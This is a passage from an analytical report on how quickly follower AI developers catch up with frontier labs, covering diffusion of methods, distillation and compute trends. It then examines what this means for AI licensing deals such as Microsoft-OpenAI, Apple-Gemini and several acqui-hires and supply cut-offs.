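A four-month lag on a benchmark can accompany a much larger difference in what people can do with the models. Epoch AI gives two reasons its own figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the models outsiders can test.

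A follower that nearly matches the leader on short tasks can still be far behind on long ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* explains this with a simple model in which a task succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the leader's AI fails on 0.1% of steps and the follower's on 0.2%. On a ten-step benchmark, they succeed 99% and 98% of the time. But the longest task that each can complete half the time is about 690 steps for the leader and 350 for the follower.

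AISI's results fit this pattern. On the short tasks, DeepSeek's open V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the network attack, it fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model seven months older than V4-Pro. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The Decoder reported that in a later test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

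Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number does not show which capabilities open models have matched. The gap also matters less once a follower is good enough for a paying customer's work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If that is right, the threat to switch to an open model became more credible between 2025 and 2026 even though the measured lag hardly changed.

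Followers' lower prices also strengthen the threat. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government that wants to summarise millions of documents could accept a model seven months behind at a small fraction of the cost.

### Falling compute requirements

Followers catch up partly because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that it fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. A regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that methods shared by the whole field reduced it roughly threefold a year. In their data, the compute needed to reach a low score fell about fivefold a year among major developers, and about fortyfold a year when smaller developers are included.

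The rates differ because the threefold rate describes what a typical developer gained as the field learnt, while the two faster rates follow the cheapest model so far to reach a low score. The faster rates therefore include the skill of the most efficient developers and any benefit from distillation. A licensor should expect rivals without special skill to follow at something like the slower rates, and the most skilled rivals to follow faster.

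How soon a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a given model depends heavily on how fast the compute needed is assumed to fall. It would take about two years at threefold a year, 17 months at fivefold, and seven or eight months at fortyfold. Some followers have been faster still. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier, with about 11 times the compute. Shared methods improving threefold a year would explain only a factor of 1.7 over that time. The rest must come from Moonshot's own work, distillation or a poor estimate of GPT-5's compute. Epoch labels that estimate speculative.

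Cheaper capability widens access, but the leaders use the same methods and put the savings into stronger models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a leader whose spending on compute grows every year with a developer on a fixed budget. Both gain from better chips and shared methods. If s is the yearly growth in effective compute that both enjoy, and i the further growth from the leader's spending, the gap in loss after t years is

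A[(s^t × C₀)^(−α) − ((s × i)^t × C₀)^(−α)]

where C₀ is the compute both start with, and A and α describe how loss falls with compute. Take s = 4, i = 4 and α = 0.1, and choose units in which the starting loss is 1 (the values are only for illustration). The gap grows to 0.25 after five years, then shrinks to 0.06 by the twentieth.

The paper proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, but generally persists on measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so it has caught up at beating humans, though not necessarily at beating the strongest chess engine. Much of what a state wants from AI, such as reliable translation, resembles beating humans, while cyber defence is more like playing against another engine.

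This calculation assumes that everyone shares improvements equally, but the leader may keep some methods secret. If it keeps enough secret that the follower's effective compute only doubles each year while the leader's still grows 16-fold, the gap peaks at 0.47 after nearly seven years. On measures with a ceiling, the follower still catches up eventually as long as some progress is shared, but a customer's three-year contract would end while the gap was still widening.

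### How methods spread

Published work is available to everyone at once. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of disclosure in 19 programming contests whose problems have no known fast solution. In the earlier contests, participants could see each other's entries immediately, while in later ones the organisers hid entries for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as hidden phases of the same length.

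Yin and Wang also studied data-science contests in which entries stayed private. Whoever held the record kept improving it at a nearly steady rate, while everyone else's chance of setting a new record fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts so far. They predict the same advantage for AI companies that keep their best models closed, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a small laboratory that licenses out its best method also gives a company with more compute the best starting point for finding the next improvement.

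Staff take know-how with them when they change employers. Some move to companies with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but pay tends to draw them to companies with more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A compute owner could hire ten researchers at the higher rate for $3.5 million a year, which may be cheaper than a licence from their current laboratory.

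Open weights let competitors study a finished model and build on it. Followers keep the copies they have, but a state that relies on open models as its fallback depends on a few companies to release new ones, and those companies change their policies. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success.

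Competitors also learn from a product without seeing inside it. Once one company shows that something works, others will invest in it because the risk of failure is much lower. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

Copying still takes time and compute. Epoch AI estimates that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and working out the details takes longer. A measured lag of four months is therefore close to the shortest possible through copying alone. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply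 copy. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, the simplest explanation for that model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at its work, having built models in the same line since 2021.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models spread through several of these channels. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 5 December. It published little about how it had trained them, but several other companies had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute.

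DeepSeek was among the quickest to catch up. It released V3, a strong conventional model, in late December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on V3. Nearly all the chip time behind R1 had gone into V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

DeepSeek was four months behind o1-preview and less than two months behind the full o1. On the ECI the lag was longer. R1's May 2025 update scored 142.2, almost level with o1's 142.7, but it came nearly six months after o1. OpenAI's next model, o3, had already scored 147 in April. OpenAI must also have had a working method before it released o1-preview in September 2024, so DeepSeek probably learnt how to train such a model more than four months after OpenAI did.

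Suppose a small laboratory had owned the method in September 2024 and offered to license it to a company with a lot of compute. The licence would have saved a buyer that could work as fast as DeepSeek about four months. Other potential customers would have needed it even less from January 2025, when they could download R1 and adapt it. A buyer without a model as good as V3 would have gained little at first, because it would have had no suitable model to apply the method to.

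### Distillation

Distillation gives a follower some of a stronger model's abilities without revealing the method behind them. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic is a competitor with a commercial interest. Even if its accusation is accurate, it does not show how much distillation improved the three companies' models.

Epoch AI tried to judge how much they could have gained. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. That alleged quantity would have been large enough to matter, since developers have distilled R1 into smaller models with only about 4 billion. The best public evidence on quality comes from those smaller models, which were built from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME), an easier set of mathematics problems (MATH)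 and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation looks far more powerful on the easy test than on the hard ones. The medium model lost fewer than five points on MATH but 24 on AIME and 22 on GPQA. A country that chose a cheap distilled model based on one benchmark could find it much weaker than expected.

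Across a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI thinks distillation probably makes a follower's compute go several times further. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but other changes also contributed. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini is much weaker on some tests. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

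Followers that train on a leader's answers also depend on the leader for access, because a closed developer can keep its best model to itself or choose its customers. They still have to do their own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task. When a small laboratory licenses out a training method and the licensee sells a model built with it, competitors can train on that model's answers. The laboratory has no control over how well the licensee guards against this.

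### A leader that stops improving

All the measured lags are for followers chasing a leader that was still advancing. They do not show how soon a follower would catch up if the leader stopped, which is what matters to a licensor that has run out of new methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the case of a stopped leader, though to find out how long two rival powers could safely keep to an agreement to pause AI development.

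In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. When the leader halts with a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing T by the lag gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. We can therefore work out u from the lag and the catch-up time, and then calculate the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion, u/(1 + u). The table shows the results for a catch-up time of 12 months.

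| Lag before the halt | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Share of the remaining gap closed each month (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | About 24% |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | About 13% |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | About 7% |

A follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that is standing still, because diffusion slows as there is less left to learn. Measured in months of the leader's former progress, the gap falls from 6 to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. The follower's own slower research has to close most of the last part of the gap.

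The 12-month catch-up time and the leads of four to eight months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as an illustration. Nobody has measured the diffusion shares, which follow from the model if those judgments are right. In Gan's fuller version, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress at a six-month lag.

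For a licensor, the early part of the catch-up matters most. Suppose the value of its method is proportional to its lead over rivals, and the licensor stops improving the method on the day it signs a one-year contract. In the six-month case, its lead averages about 2.2 months over that year, so the contract is worth little more than a third of one from a licensor that stays six months ahead. By the end of the year the lead is gone, and the licensee has no reason to renew. The model fits companies without a licence better than the licensee, whose staff have the method from the start.

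If the licensor keeps improving at half its former speed, its lead settles at about 2.2 months instead of disappearing. The licensor loses the lead only if its progress becomes slower than the follower's own research, which in this case runs at about a fifth of the licensor's former speed. Secrecy that halved the rate of diffusion after the halt would delay the follower by only about four months.

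But the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows. If its speed doubled, the 12 months would shrink to about eight. Gan's fuller version assumes that compute doubles every six months. In that version, a follower that starts catching up one year into a mutual pause needs 8.6 months to close the same gap, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. A follower that starts with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, needs only 4.4 months.

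## Licences and supply cut-offs between AI firms

If methods spread within months, a laboratory that licenses them to a company with far more compute should get worse terms at each renegotiation. The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of this. In 2019 OpenAI had research talent but little hardware, while Microsoft had data centres but no comparable language models. The two companies have rewritten their terms several times since, and Microsoft's accounts show some of the payments between them.

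### Seven years of revisions

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). In return, OpenAI made Microsoft's Azure its only cloud provider and named Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the technology it chose to license. But OpenAI licensed only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, according to Fortune (2025).

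TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft e OpenAI* lists further commitments, in euros, equal to about $2 billion in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and $750 million in October 2024. The table compares four versions of the agreement. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Term | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud; Microsoft is its preferred commercial partner | Azure remains the only cloud; Microsoft is the only other company selling OpenAI's models | Exclusive licence, and API sales only through Azure, until AGI; other products on any cloud | Non-exclusive licence; all products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
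| What OpenAI licensed | Some pre-AGI technology | Models, for use across Microsoft's products | Models and products, even after AGI; research methods for a shorter time; no consumer hardware | Models and products; the companies did not mention research methods |
| AGI clause | AGI falls outside the licence | OpenAI alone decides when it has reached AGI | An independent panel must verify AGI, which ends exclusivity, research rights and revenue sharing | Reportedly gone |
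| End date | Not public | 2030 | 2032 for models and products; 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first, for research | 2032 for the licence; 2030 for OpenAI's payments |
| Revenue share | Not public | Reportedly 20% in each direction | Continues until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | Only OpenAI pays, at the same percentage as before and up to a cap |
| Cloud commitments | OpenAI uses Azure | OpenAI uses Azure; from January 2025 Microsoft has only a right of first refusal | OpenAI buys $250 billion more of Azure; the right of first refusal ends | Azure stays the "primary" cloud; no new purchase announced |

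Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the October 2025 terms in OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025), and the April 2026 terms in Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Evidence on the earlier versions is thinner. Microsoft confirmed the 2030 end date in January 2025, when it stopped being OpenAI's only cloud provider but kept a right to match other offers for new capacity. The revenue-share figures come from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, and TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20%.

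### Threats on both sides

The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI threaten to withhold future technology, because OpenAI itself judged when its obligation to share would end. Fortune reports that the clause looked like a way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* reports that OpenAI could also have stopped paying Microsoft once it reached AGI.

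The threat became more serious as the models improved, because a declaration would have been easier to believe and the withheld technology more valuable. But OpenAI could have carried it out only once, and doing so would have caused a conflict with the company that ran its servers.

Microsoft's best threat against OpenAI was to hire its staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated Altman within days, and Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing models and the machines to run them, so with the staff as well it would have had little need for OpenAI, regardless of the contract's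 terms on future technology.

### What each side got in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay out profits but also commits itself to a public purpose. It needed Microsoft's consent for the change, and its investor SoftBank had said it might cut a planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Microsoft could therefore hold up a change worth tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI, whatever the state of either company's research.

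Microsoft used this position to extend its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own, and it promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion.

OpenAI was able to restructure and gained more freedom to deal with others. It could buy computing power elsewhere without offering Microsoft the business first, develop some products with other companies, release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud.

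The companies also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's finished models would last longer than its rights to OpenAI's know-how. The longer-lasting rights cover model weights, model architecture and the code for running and tuning models. Microsoft's rights to research, which end in 2030 at the latest, cover the secret methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, as well as models intended only for research or internal use. A small laboratory might want to copy this arrangement, because know-how is the part of a licence that helps the licensee do without the licensor.

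The new contract also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the previous one had restricted it. However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The companies did not publish the thresholds or say what would happen when Microsoft reached one. If the thresholds work as a ceiling, they stop a licensee with a lot of compute from combining the licensor's methods with a much bigger cluster.

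A compute ceiling would be easier to enforce than most limits on the use of a method, because a large training run leaves records of the chips and power it used. OpenAI would still have to prove that the run used its methods. Microsoft could say that its researchers had found them independently, and this would be hard to check because the companies had worked together for six years.

### The end of exclusivity in April 2026

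By early 2026 OpenAI had several suppliers besides Microsoft. It had agreed in 2025 to use Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon became the only outside cloud company to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In late March OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round, nearly ten times the total Microsoft had committed since 2019.

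OpenAI's deal with Amazon seemed to conflict with Azure's exclusive rights, and Windows Central reports that Microsoft considered legal action. According to The Information, as summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon led directly to the new negotiations, which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, conducted in person. OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, had told staff in a leaked memo that the Microsoft partnership "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are."

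Under its new deal with Microsoft, OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. Those payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technological progress, so declaring AGI could not end them. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales and kept its licence until 2032. Nadella told investors that Microsoft planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026).

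How much Microsoft gave up depends on the cap, which neither company has published. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports an unconfirmed figure of $38 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's revenue is $60 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2028, $150 billion in 2029 and $200 billion in 2030. Without a cap, Microsoft would receive $102 billion over the four years, or $32 billion if the AGI panel ended the payments after 2028. A certain $38 billion would be worth more than the average uncapped payment only if the chance of the panel ending payments that early were above about 90%.

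On these figures, Microsoft gave up a lot of money for certainty. But the cap might also count payments OpenAI has already made, and growth might be slower. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so each dollar of revenue share it gives up costs it roughly 75 cents.

Licensees usually pay licensors, but here the licensor, OpenAI, pays Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. These payments are in return for the cash and computing power Microsoft provided early on, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell.

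The Decoder and Verdict report that the companies removed the AGI clause, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* found its fate unclear. The companies' announcements confirm only that revenue sharing no longer depends on technological progress and that the licence to models and products runs to 2032. They do not mention the compute thresholds or the research rights, which under the October terms would have ended when the panel verified AGI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft still has access to OpenAI's unpublished methods, which is the most important question for judging how long OpenAI's leverage will last.

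### A supposed change in July 2026

Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported on 28 July that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership again and that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. This was probably a late report of the April agreement, which had already ended that exclusivity. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 (*Form 10-K*, 2026) mentions changes in October 2025 and April 2026 but none in July. In November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'OpenAI Is Going To Eat Microsoft Alive' Remark Returns* still described the 27 April agreement as the amended one.

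### Did Microsoft's growth weaken OpenAI?

According to Microsoft's annual report, the original cost of its servers, network equipment and software rose 63%, from $132.8 billion in June 2025 to $215.9 billion a year later. Over the same period, OpenAI was released from Microsoft's right of first refusal and then from Azure's exclusivity. A licensor therefore does not necessarily weaken as its licensee's compute grows.

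The most likely reason is that OpenAI's alternatives improved even faster than Microsoft's. Amazon and Google were also building data centres, and both wanted OpenAI's business. In the bargaining formula, growth across the cloud industry raised the outside options of both licensor and licensee. Teece's prediction that compute owners take most of the profit had an exception for a laboratory that can get several owners to bid against each other, as OpenAI did.

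Until October 2025, the contract also limited Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI itself, which probably held back its alternatives to OpenAI. By June 2026 Microsoft had its own frontier models, which Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, presents as a way to rely less on OpenAI. It had offered xAI's Grok models on Azure since May 2025 and had invested in Anthropic. In the quarter to June 2026 it recorded gains of $3.4 billion on its OpenAI investment and $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

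Microsoft's progress may affect the next negotiation more than the last one. If its own models are nearly as good as OpenAI's when the licence ends in 2032, Microsoft will have little reason to pay for a renewal, and OpenAI will have less leverage. If OpenAI is still well ahead, Microsoft will be negotiating with a supplier that can sell to all its competitors. The six months between the October and April agreements are too short to show which is more likely.

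One part of the April terms already fits the theory that licensors weaken. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of certain sales to use its models. It now pays nothing, although it can still use them for six more years. OpenAI gained in its other businesses but lost the income that most resembles a licence fee. A laboratory with no products could not have accepted this trade, because the fee would have been its whole income.

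OpenAI is also a poor precedent for a laboratory or state without compute. It rented computing power on a scale that few governments could match, ChatGPT gave it a mass market, and its licence to Microsoft was one of several sources of income. In 2019, though, it acted much as a small laboratory would, accepting exclusivity in exchange for machines and cash. Those resources let it grow strong enough to renegotiate.

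### Dependence in both directions

Microsoft now earns so much from OpenAI that losing the revenue would hurt. Its annual report puts that revenue, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, at $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026, about 7% of Microsoft's total. In the next quarter, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). An analysis of Microsoft's filings attributed around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, according to Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026).

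OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of the year's revenue. That debt gives Microsoft a strong interest in keeping OpenAI solvent, and Microsoft's $250 billion contract is valuable only if OpenAI can pay. This may be one reason Microsoft let OpenAI seek new markets and investors.

OpenAI also depends on Microsoft, and not only for servers. On 12 November 2026, an outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, disrupted the tools that connect ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to customers' email and calendars, IBTimes UK reported. The outage was accidental, but it showed how much AI companies that sell office assistants rely on access to the software their customers already use. Microsoft controls that access, and AI companies cannot replace it by building a better language model.

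### Other explanations for the revisions

OpenAI's need for capital explains much of what happened, even if the value of its methods did not change. Tom's Hardware cites a January 2026 projection that OpenAI would run out of money by the end of 2027. Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion in total, so OpenAI had to find other investors. Amazon offered far more but wanted OpenAI's products on its own cloud, which Azure's exclusivity blocked.

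Dropping exclusivity can benefit both Microsoft and OpenAI, whichever has the stronger position. Suppose exclusivity is worth $5 billion to Microsoft but costs OpenAI $12 billion in lost sales and investment. Ending it produces a combined gain of $7 billion, and both companies benefit if OpenAI compensates Microsoft enough. The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI may have been part of that compensation. If so, the April agreement would be evidence that exclusivity had become expensive, but weak evidence about who had more leverage.

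Microsoft also had less use for exclusivity than before. Its data centres could not meet demand, so if OpenAI moved some work to Amazon, Microsoft could sell the freed capacity to other customers. It would also need to spend less on data centres for a single customer with uncertain finances. When Microsoft gives up a right, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI forced it to or Microsoft no longer wanted the right.

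OpenAI's restructuring explains its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft better than the April 2026 one, because Microsoft's consent was valuable only until OpenAI had converted. By April Microsoft had lost this leverage, and the terms moved further in OpenAI's favour. The timing supports the idea that much of Microsoft's power the previous autumn came from its control over the conversion rather than from compute.

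Regulators may have made exclusivity less attractive, though the evidence for this is weaker. Microsoft gave up its seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. Britain's competition authority concluded in March 2025, after more than a year, that the partnership did not amount to a merger. Neither company has said that competition law influenced the terms of 2025 or 2026.

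These explanations overlap, and evidence from one pair of companies is not enough to tell them apart, because nobody can observe the terms OpenAI would have got if Microsoft had stopped building data centres.

### Apple as a customer for Gemini

Apple's deal with Google shows that a company without its own frontier model can still have leverage if it controls access to customers. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini models. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, but neither company confirmed the price.

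If the report is right, Apple pays less than 50 cents a year for each of its more than two billion active devices. It could ask for a low price because OpenAI and Anthropic were also possible suppliers, and all three companies would have valued a place on the iPhone. Google had another reason to accept a low price. It already paid Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in an American antitrust case, and would not have wanted iPhone users to take their questions to a rival AI company first.

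Apple also avoided some of the risks of hosted access by running the models on its own equipment. Google still controls the supply of newer models, and Apple's position would weaken if the other frontier developers fell behind or decided not to sell.

A state could imitate Apple by offering a supplier access to a large group of users, such as all its schools or public offices. But few governments can deliver customers as rich and as easy to reach as iPhone owners. Apple could also pay for its own research if the talks failed.

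### Licences that come with the staff

Some companies acquire another firm's know-how by paying to license its technology and hiring its staff, while the seller usually continues as a separate company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, co-founders of the AI developer Inflection, and most of its roughly 70 staff. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models.

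Google made a similar agreement in August 2024 with Character.AI, a chatbot company, for a reported $2.7 billion. Under the deal, Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the Transformer who had left Google three years earlier, returned with his co-founder and some of their research team. In December 2025 the chip designer Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence and its founder, Jonathan Ross, would join Nvidia with other staff. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation in a funding round three months before.

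These prices suggest that buyers valued the people more than the rights to the technology. Competitors can buy the same rights if a licence is non-exclusive, but they can't employ the same engineers at the same time. Microsoft had little use for Inflection's models, since they were already behind the leaders in 2024 and it had OpenAI's.

Hiring also eases Arrow's problem, that a buyer must price a secret before seeing it, because the buyer can judge researchers by their past work. The buyer gets the unwritten knowledge that helps a method work on a larger cluster, where new problems appear. The buyer pays the seller at the start, before the seller's leverage fades.

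But the licensor has almost nothing left to license afterwards. Inflection turned from consumer chatbots to services for businesses, and Character.AI said that it would rely more on models made by others. Neither is likely to get a comparable fee again. Investors and founders can do very well from such a deal, but a government that had financed the laboratory to gain influence over AI would lose that influence when the staff moved abroad. To keep some, it would have to persuade researchers to stay, which is difficult when a compute owner can offer them more money and chips.

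The Inflection deal also gave Microsoft people who could build an alternative to OpenAI, for perhaps $650 million. Microsoft had committed twenty times as much to OpenAI itself. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business and later its own model development. But Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how fully it could use the new staff, so the deal brought little leverage until the October 2025 agreement relaxed those limits.

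### A supplier that stops selling

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor makes a code editor in which programmers can ask AI models to write and correct software. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, which gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare.

A change of owner had made Cursor, an important customer, part of a competitor, though its product had not changed. Each request Cursor sent could now help xAI learn about OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had its own coding tool, Codex, and could hope to win over some of Cursor's users. Both factors meant OpenAI had less to lose by refusing Cursor's business.

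Cursor's users could choose models from several developers, so the product could survive without OpenAI's. But the other developers also compete with xAI and could make the same decision, which makes them less reliable as alternatives.

Anthropic had acted faster in a similar case. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another maker of AI coding tools, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's technology and hired the chief executive and some of his colleagues, and another start-up bought the rest of the company.

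The notice periods differed widely, which supports Hydari and Muzaffar's advice that dependent firms should negotiate one. A customer should also find out whether a change of ownership allows the supplier to stop supplying it. For a state, the equivalent of a change of ownership might be founding a national AI company or sharing its systems with an ally that a supplier regards as a competitor. Either step could make the state's access less safe than when it was only a buyer.

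These decisions also harm suppliers. OpenAI loses Cursor's payments, and its other large customers have learnt that their access may depend on who acquires them. Some will probably split their spending among several developers. A small customer cannot hurt OpenAI much this way, but a supplier that cut off many customers would give them all a reason to invest in alternatives.

### How much contracts can prove

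Microsoft and OpenAI announced in April that Azure gets OpenAI's products first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide the technical features they need. Read literally, this lets OpenAI go elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Windows Central paraphrased the condition as "cannot, or chooses not to", which would be much easier for OpenAI to meet. The full contract may settle the point, but the companies have published only summaries.

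Microsoft's annual report is stronger evidence than any announcement, because auditors check it and Microsoft can be punished for misleading investors. But it reports revenue from OpenAI as a single figure that combines payments for computing power with OpenAI's revenue share, so readers cannot work out what either company pays for technology. The reported prices of the Apple, Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals have no comparable backing, and even a correct total would not show how much the buyer paid for the licence and how much for the staff.

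The publicly known deals are also unrepresentative, because outsiders hear about contracts when the parties are famous, the sums are large or the relationship breaks down. If a small laboratory licensed a training method to a cloud company and received a worse price two years later, there would probably be no announcement. The known cases are therefore most informative about large American companies and reveal very little about the weaker licensors whose position matters most to middle powers.

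There seems to be no study that measures licensors' power across AI contracts, as Lerner and Merges did for biotechnology alliances. The nearest equivalent is a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which used legal orders to obtain documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. All three involved large investments by cloud companies, and the staff found that the terms included shares of revenue, some rights of consultation or control, and commitments to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The report does not estimate who had more bargaining power or how that changed.

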